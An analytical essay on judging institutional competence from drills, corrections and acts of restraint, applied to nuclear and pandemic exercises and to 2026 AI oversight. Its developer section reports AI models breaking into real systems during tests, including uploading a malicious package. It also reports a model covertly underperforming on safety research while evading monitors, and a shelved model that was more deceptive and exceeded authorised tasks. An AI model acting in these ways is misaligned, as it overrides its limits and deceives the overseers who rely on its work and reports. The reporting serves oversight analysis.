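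NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the inspectors' current instructions, makes the company's review of its own performance a central part of the test. The inspectors note the weaknesses they see but don't tell the company about them until it has finished its review and senior managers have seen the conclusions. Under NRC's *Reactor Safety—Emergency Preparedness* (2021), a weakness in staff performance is not a violation if the company finds it and corrects it in time, but failing to do either is a violation.

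This arrangement reduces the conflict between candour and enforcement, because a company is safer admitting a mistake than hoping nobody noticed. It also lets the assessor roughly estimate what share of its own weaknesses the company can detect. If the inspectors find eight weaknesses and the company independently finds six of them, the estimate is three-quarters. The true share may be lower, since both sides will tend to notice the most obvious weaknesses.

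The instructions also deal with several ways of faking a drill. The people running the exercise may give staff only the information they would have had, or could have discovered, in a real emergency. Even asking "Are you sure that's correct?" counts as prompting, and a graded task that staff complete after being prompted is usually marked as failed. The NRC can require another exercise if the scenario leaks or if the same staff recently practised most of it.

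FEMA has a similar power over the authorities outside the plant. Under a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, the agency must promptly report any deficiencies to the state in writing. The state must then show that it has corrected them, if necessary by holding another exercise.

The drills are still limited as evidence, because companies know the date and can rehearse, and real emergencies at American reactors are too rare to show whether good scores predict a good response. The scores may soon matter more, because NRC (2026) has proposed letting all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning.

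### Two pandemic exercises before COVID-19

Britain held Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons. They worked from their usual workplaces where possible and responded to an imaginary flu that could infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) found that Britain's command structures were sound but that its plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Nobody had an overview of all the plans, and some organisations relied on their staff's memories of the 2009 flu pandemic. Local officials doubted that social care services could support all the patients hospitals planned to discharge.

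The United States ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, from 13 to 16 August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, and simulated a new bird flu spreading between people. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the Department of Health and Human Services, describes serious gaps:

- The department was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments.
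- It would immediately need more than $10 billion that it did not have.
- The country could not make enough masks, syringes, drugs or vaccines, and could not count on importing them.
- States were confused about how to request supplies.

Both exercises gave governments a frank and detailed list of problems before the COVID-19 pandemic began, though neither was a perfect rehearsal for it. Both simulated influenza, and Cygnus started in the seventh week of the simulated response, so it did not test how well Britain could detect an outbreak or contain it early.

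Much of this work went unfinished. The British report listed 22 lessons but only suggested that organisations review them "to assess if any further action is appropriate". NHS Providers' *Covid 19 public inquiry module 1 week 1* records that the British Medical Association and others accused the government of failing to carry out recommendations from Cygnus and other exercises. Peters, in *Lloyd*, reports that the inquiry received evidence that the lessons were kept secret from local government, which would have had to act on many of them.

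HuffPost relays a New York Times report that the US administration did little about many of the lessons of Crimson Contagion. That failure is easier to excuse than Britain's, because the exercise took place only about five months before the pandemic reached the United States, while Britain had more than three years. Five months was too short a time to build factories, but the government could have settled who was in charge.

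### Corrections as better evidence than drills

Both countries would have done well if an assessor had given credit for holding large, realistic exercises and writing honest reports, but an assessor who came back to see what had changed would have had more reason to worry. Correcting the weaknesses a drill exposes is a better indicator of competence than the drill itself. A drill mainly shows how an institution performs on one day, while the correction shows whether its managers can take in bad news, find the money and change how people work, as they would need to when a real emergency does not follow the plan. However, a drill or a real event has to expose a weakness before anyone can correct it.

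The assessor also has to check that a correction fixed the problem. Suppose a team has a 50 percent chance of doing a task properly. If it fails and nobody retrains it, it still has a 50 percent chance of succeeding next time, and its managers might then honestly believe they had solved the problem. The chance of three successes in a row is only 12.5 percent. The NRC tells its inspectors not to treat a single success as proof, because one well-drilled team may be responsible for it. It also tells them not to treat a single repeated weakness as proof that the company has failed to correct it.

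Institutions can game corrections by listing only problems that are easy to solve or by rewriting a procedure without training anyone to use it. To prevent this, outsiders could choose which weaknesses to follow up and test the same skill in a different scenario.

Britain has since paid more attention to exercises than to independent checks. The official COVID-19 inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for preparedness, according to REHIS. The government's June 2025 updates covered its work on regular exercises and on publishing their findings (UK Government, 2025). But Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers had avoided agreeing to the independent body. Without one, the departments that failed to correct weaknesses after Cygnus may again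 decide for themselves whether they have done enough.

### Announced and unannounced tests

An institution that knows when a test is coming can bring in its best staff, update its documents and rehearse. Cygnus participants had months to prepare, and some organisations wrote plans specially for it. That makes the poor result more worrying, because the country was unready even with that warning.

Failing an announced test is therefore strong evidence of weakness, but passing one is not very reassuring. Suppose that half of all institutions are competent and that the two kinds of test have these pass rates:

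| | Competent institutions that pass | Incompetent institutions that pass | Probability of competence after a pass | Probability of competence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Unannounced | 85% | 15% | 85% | 15% |

An unannounced test is much better than an announced one at identifying competent institutions. It also fails more of them, because even a good team may be having a bad day or have two people on leave.

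The Gujarat experiment provides some evidence about how much warning matters. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants could have turned on their pollution controls for the day, while the colleges made surprise checks. Under the new system, the compliance rate was only about five percentage points higher in the audits than in the surprise checks. If auditors never exaggerated pollution, preparation raised the rate in the audits by at most about five points, and the much larger gap under the old system came mainly from false reporting. But the experiment did not randomly vary whether visits were announced, and rehearsal probably helps more in an emergency drill than in a pollution test.

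Surprise is impractical for some tests. Nobody could summon 950 officials without warning for a three-day exercise, and a sudden drill in a busy hospital could harm patients. Assessors can instead test smaller parts of the response without warning. They could call out a plant's emergency team at 3 a.m. and time its arrival, or ask a health department to find 10,000 masks in its stores by noon. A full, announced exercise can then show how the parts work together.

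### Acts of restraint

Evidence of competence can also come from decisions that an institution would have preferred to avoid. A company might stop a profitable activity because of a safety concern, as OpenAI did when it shelved a planned model in 2026. A government might publish findings that embarrass it, or a regulator might punish a firm with powerful friends. A careless institution would find these choices harder, because it gives less weight to safety and has more to hide.

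In 2009, Gujarat's pollution regulator sought out researchers to help reform its audit system, and allowed an experiment that exposed the system as largely corrupt. It then changed the rules for the whole state. A regulator that did not intend to fix the problem would have had little reason to invite this embarrassment. By contrast, the American government restricted the Crimson Contagion report to people who needed to know, and told them to keep it in a locked container when unattended. It released the report in September 2020, after someone requested it under freedom of information law.

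Institutions can stage restraint. A company could announce a product it never expected to sell and then cancel it for safety reasons. A government could wait to punish a favoured firm until its owner had fallen out with the president. To judge what an institution really gave up, an assessor needs evidence from before the decision, such as sales forecasts or internal messages. Timing also matters. China's huge fine on the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng came after a public scandal, when leniency might have hurt the government more than punishment. The fine would have been much better evidence if officials had imposed it while the company was still respected.

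Restraint is also rare, and a well-run institution may have few occasions for it. Suppose that over ten years a good company has two faults serious enough to justify a shutdown, while a bad one has ten. If the good company shuts down both times and the bad one shuts down three times, the bad company can show an assessor more shutdowns. The assessor should therefore ask how often the company stopped when it had reason to, which means finding the cases where it carried on. Employees who recommended a halt and were overruled would be a good source.

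Even a good record of restraint shows willingness more than skill. A regulator that refuses every application never has to show that it can tell a safe reactor from a dangerous one. A short record may also contain no occasions for restraint. If serious faults arise at random about once every five years, a company has a 55 percent chance of going three years without one. An assessor who finds no acts of restraint in that time should not count their absence against the company if there is also no sign that it ignored a reason to stop.

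## How AI developers and their overseers measure up

AI developers and the officials who oversee them have short track records, but events in 2026 tested both. Models from several companies broke into real computer systems, the American government began deciding when new models could be released, and OpenAI shelved a model that fell short of the company's standards. An assessor could read most of these facts favourably or unfavourably, and would need further evidence to choose.

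### How the US government clears new models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

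The system soon looked less voluntary. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, on 12 June, which cut off public access to both. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

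In the government's favour, officials acted on a new danger within weeks and held back the products of two powerful companies, which many regulators are reluctant to do. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that the order creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a compulsory system would need.

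The delay to OpenAI's model is better evidence of the government's willingness to act than the restrictions on Anthropic are. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, so officials may have found it easy to restrict that company. Officials had less reason to act against OpenAI, which had agreed to supply the department's classified systems. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration's motives, but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

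However, without published standards, outsiders cannot judge whether GPT-5.6 needed 12 days of restriction, or whether 12 days was enough. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Officials finished the voluntary framework by August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. CBS News reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same in October. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, adds that it is unclear which models the framework covers.

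Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that has never seen a test cannot train a model to pass it. But this does not justify hiding the procedure. The FAA publishes its checklist and ratings but not its detailed reports. The officials could similarly publish how many models they have examined, how long the examinations took and how many models they delayed.

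The order mostly sets a capability threshold, because officials test the model and not its developer. It also covers only cyber abilities, so a model could pass easily and still be hard for its developer to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that developers can decline to take part, that officials may define the covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

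The order does require developers and officials to judge institutions when they choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that this status has no established criteria. Without criteria, a power company that wanted the status would not know what to improve, and outsiders could not tell whether officials had chosen partners for their competence or their connections.

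The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, since these centres do not depend on developers for money. That would avoid the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. But several of the centres work for the agencies whose tests they would check, so they might be reluctant to criticise the government.

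### A testing centre without a permanent head

The Commerce Department has a small unit for evaluating advanced models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump signed an order in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

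The centre has had three heads this year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, has been acting head since then. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

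An acting head can run an office well, and NIST's director at least knows the organisation. But testers need someone who can defend an unwelcome finding, and an acting head who also runs another agency has less time for that. The repeated changes also make it harder to build the unwritten knowledge an institution gains by operating.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. On that budget, the centre could not examine every model thoroughly by itself. The government's total capacity is larger, because the order gives the main decision to the NSA, so the government as a whole may still be able to do so.

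It is also unclear why the centre stopped publishing its reports. Officials may have moved the work into classified channels for good reasons, or they may want to avoid embarrassing the industry. Congress began asking for an explanation in August. The Associated Press contrasts the centre with America's car safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. An assessor with security clearance could find out whether the centre is still testing models and whether developers have fixed the problems it found.

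Reporting to the White House could give the centre more influence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters think closer ties could also bring the centre more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

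An informal arrangement makes this worry harder to dismiss, because staff may have no written rule to cite if someone asks them to soften a result, as happened at the World Bank. The best evidence of the centre's independence would be a case where its testers reported a serious problem with a well-connected company's model and the government acted on the finding.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. That could make the centre more stable, but it would not show that the centre's tests were any good.

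Britain's AI Security Institute has published research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. The American government has reportedly asked to test new models before the institute sees them. This could be a sensible precaution if a model might reveal weaknesses in American systems. But if the British testers then got a model too late to influence its release, the decision would lose a second, independent check. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

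### What developers did and disclosed

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to the safety chief, Saachi Jain (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

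Cancelling a planned launch can be credible evidence of restraint, because the company may give up revenue. The evidence is weaker if OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel, since few customers want a model that goes beyond its instructions. The delay may also have done OpenAI little harm, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also wrote the standard and judged the result itself. The most informative check would be to run the cancelled model and Astra through the same tests. If Astra did much better, OpenAI had probably corrected a fault. If Astra did about as well and OpenAI had relaxed the standard, the company held back for only a few weeks.

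Anthropic's disclosures are harder to interpret. Between 30 July and 9 September it reported four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

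A company that publishes four failures and calls its own models' behaviour misaligned is being fairly candid. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. Counting disclosed incidents would be a poor way to rank the companies, just as counting near misses would be a poor way to rank nuclear plants.

But the incidents also count against Anthropic's management of its tests, because keeping a dangerous test away from the internet does not require solving a deep problem in AI research. To judge how serious the failure was, an assessor should ask when each incident happened, who noticed it and how long that took. If staff found four old incidents by searching their records after the first discovery, the company's response would be reassuring. A new incident after Anthropic thought it had fixed the problem would be much worse.

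Such questions are difficult to answer if companies choose what to report. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, which studies AI law, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate serious cases and more information about how companies use models internally. Reports from outsiders can also provide a check. British government testers reported an incident involving a Claude model that is not among Anthropic's four.

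In November 2026 OpenAI reported a failure of its own oversight. According to its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research and did not disclose this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when they presented it as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

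OpenAI deserves credit because its staff noticed something wrong, measured it against an earlier model and published an embarrassing result. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. But a developer needs to know when a model is not doing what it appears to be doing, and here the systems meant to detect this mostly failed. The finding also weakens any indicator based on how much safety research a company does with AI, because a company could run twice as many projects and learn less than it thinks.

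OpenAI's next step will be better evidence than the disclosure. It could ask outsiders to prepare cases its monitors have not encountered, and publish the share the monitors catch. An improvement on the old cases alone might show only that engineers had adjusted the monitors to fit those cases.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accuses all three leading developers of walking back or working around their own safety commitments in the past two years. It gives no examples, so the charge needs checking case by case. A company that can rewrite a rule whenever it becomes expensive has not really committed to it, but some changes may be improvements. For example, a company that wrote its rules before anyone understood the risks might find that one of them requires a useless test.

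The timing of a change to a company's safety rules can help show whether the change was justified. A company that relaxes a rule shortly before a new model would have broken it deserves suspicion, especially if it adds nothing in its place. Developers could make such changes easier to judge by keeping every version of their rules public and testing the next model against both the old and new versions. If the model passes under both, the change probably did not let a dangerous product through.

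### A backlog of software flaws

The harm an AI model can do also depends on how quickly the rest of society can respond. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, which means only about 4 percent were marked as fixed.

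AI now finds flaws much faster than people can repair them. At 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need about four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. Meanwhile, attackers with similar models might find the same flaws.

A single count cannot show how fast maintainers work, though. Suppose they fix every flaw 90 days after hearing about it. If reports arrived evenly over a year, 75 percent would be fixed by the end of the year. If 96 percent arrived in the last 90 days, only 4 percent would be fixed, even though the maintainers worked just as fast. A better indicator is the share of flaws fixed within 90 days of being reported, leaving out any reported too recently to tell.

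The count also gives every flaw equal weight. A maintainer who repairs the ten most dangerous flaws and postpones 90 trivial ones is setting sensible priorities, but has fixed only 10 percent. Some reports may be duplicates or mistakes, and some flaws may have been fixed without anyone updating the ledger. Even a correct entry shows only that a repair exists, and a hospital that has not installed it is still exposed.

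The backlog is also not a direct measure of Anthropic's competence, because the company controls how many flaws it reports and how well it explains them, but not how many programmers maintain the software. It could reasonably send the most serious reports first and help with repairs. An assessor should ask whether the reports included enough information to act on, and whether Anthropic slowed down or offered help when maintainers fell behind.

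In June, Trump anticipated part of this problem by ordering officials to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to confirm software flaws, decide which to repair first and coordinate the distribution of fixes. This is a sensible response to a shortage of maintainers' time, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads the work, did not specifically request 2027 funding for it. The clearinghouse's existence would therefore be weak evidence of capacity, and a fall in the time taken to fix serious flaws would be much stronger evidence.

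### National readiness scores

Qiao and colleagues try to assess how well governments have prepared for frontier AI. Their November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference covers 24 countries and 22 broad indicators, such as incident reporting and independent verification. The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, which the researchers answered mainly from laws, official announcements and other public documents available by 31 August 2026. Each country gets a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The report gives no overall country scores or rankings.

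Countries in tiers S and A have what the report calls "relatively stable arrangements". These are much more common for setting standards than for controlling what companies release:

| Capacity | Share of countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Safety research | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | Over 40% |
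| Emergency response and later review | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Control of deployment | About a fifth |

The method partly guards against isomorphic mimicry. Qiao and colleagues do not treat adopting a rule as proof that anyone applies it, and many of their questions require a record of enforcement, an exercise or a response to a real incident. They also avoid averaging, so good standards cannot hide a lack of incident reporting.

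Even so, a country can reach a high tier by doing little. On laws and ethical rules, tier A requires at least one item from a list of legal measures and one regulatory action. A bill submitted to parliament counts as a legal measure, and a regulator's meeting about a particular AI product counts as an action, so a country could be in tier A without any AI law in force. For the question about a national AI safety institute, it is enough that one exists, so the American centre would count even without a permanent head.

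Relying on public documents can also make a country look weaker than it is. The researchers acknowledge that a "no" means only that they found no evidence. The NSA's classified test might be excellent but could get little credit under this method, perhaps less than another country's poor test with an impressive published description.

The lead authors' and contributors' affiliations are another reason for caution. China is one of the countries assessed, two of the three lead authors work at Chinese institutions, and the contributors include Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud. The third lead author is at Cambridge, and other contributors come from several countries. These affiliations do not show bias, and the report does not rank the countries, which reduces the temptation to favor one. The report also names its sources and criteria, so a team with no stake in the results could redo a random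 sample of the answers.

The report explains how researchers checked their evidence, but it does not test whether countries in higher tiers handle AI incidents better, partly because the scores are new. The authors also warn against reading the scores as a judgement of any country's capacity to govern AI. Using them to decide where a company may deploy a dangerous model would ignore that warning.

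Testing the scores will be difficult. With 24 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If researchers tested all 22 indicators separately and none predicted anything, there would still be a 68 percent chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests were independent. High-income countries also score higher on readiness overall, so the scores might mainly reflect wealth, as pandemic preparedness scores may have.

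Incident counts partly reflect how well a country reports incidents, so researchers could instead measure how long each country's authorities take to warn hospitals, banks and power companies after news of a serious AI incident abroad. If they chose this measure before the next incident and compared countries with similar incomes, they could begin to learn whether the tiers predict anything useful.
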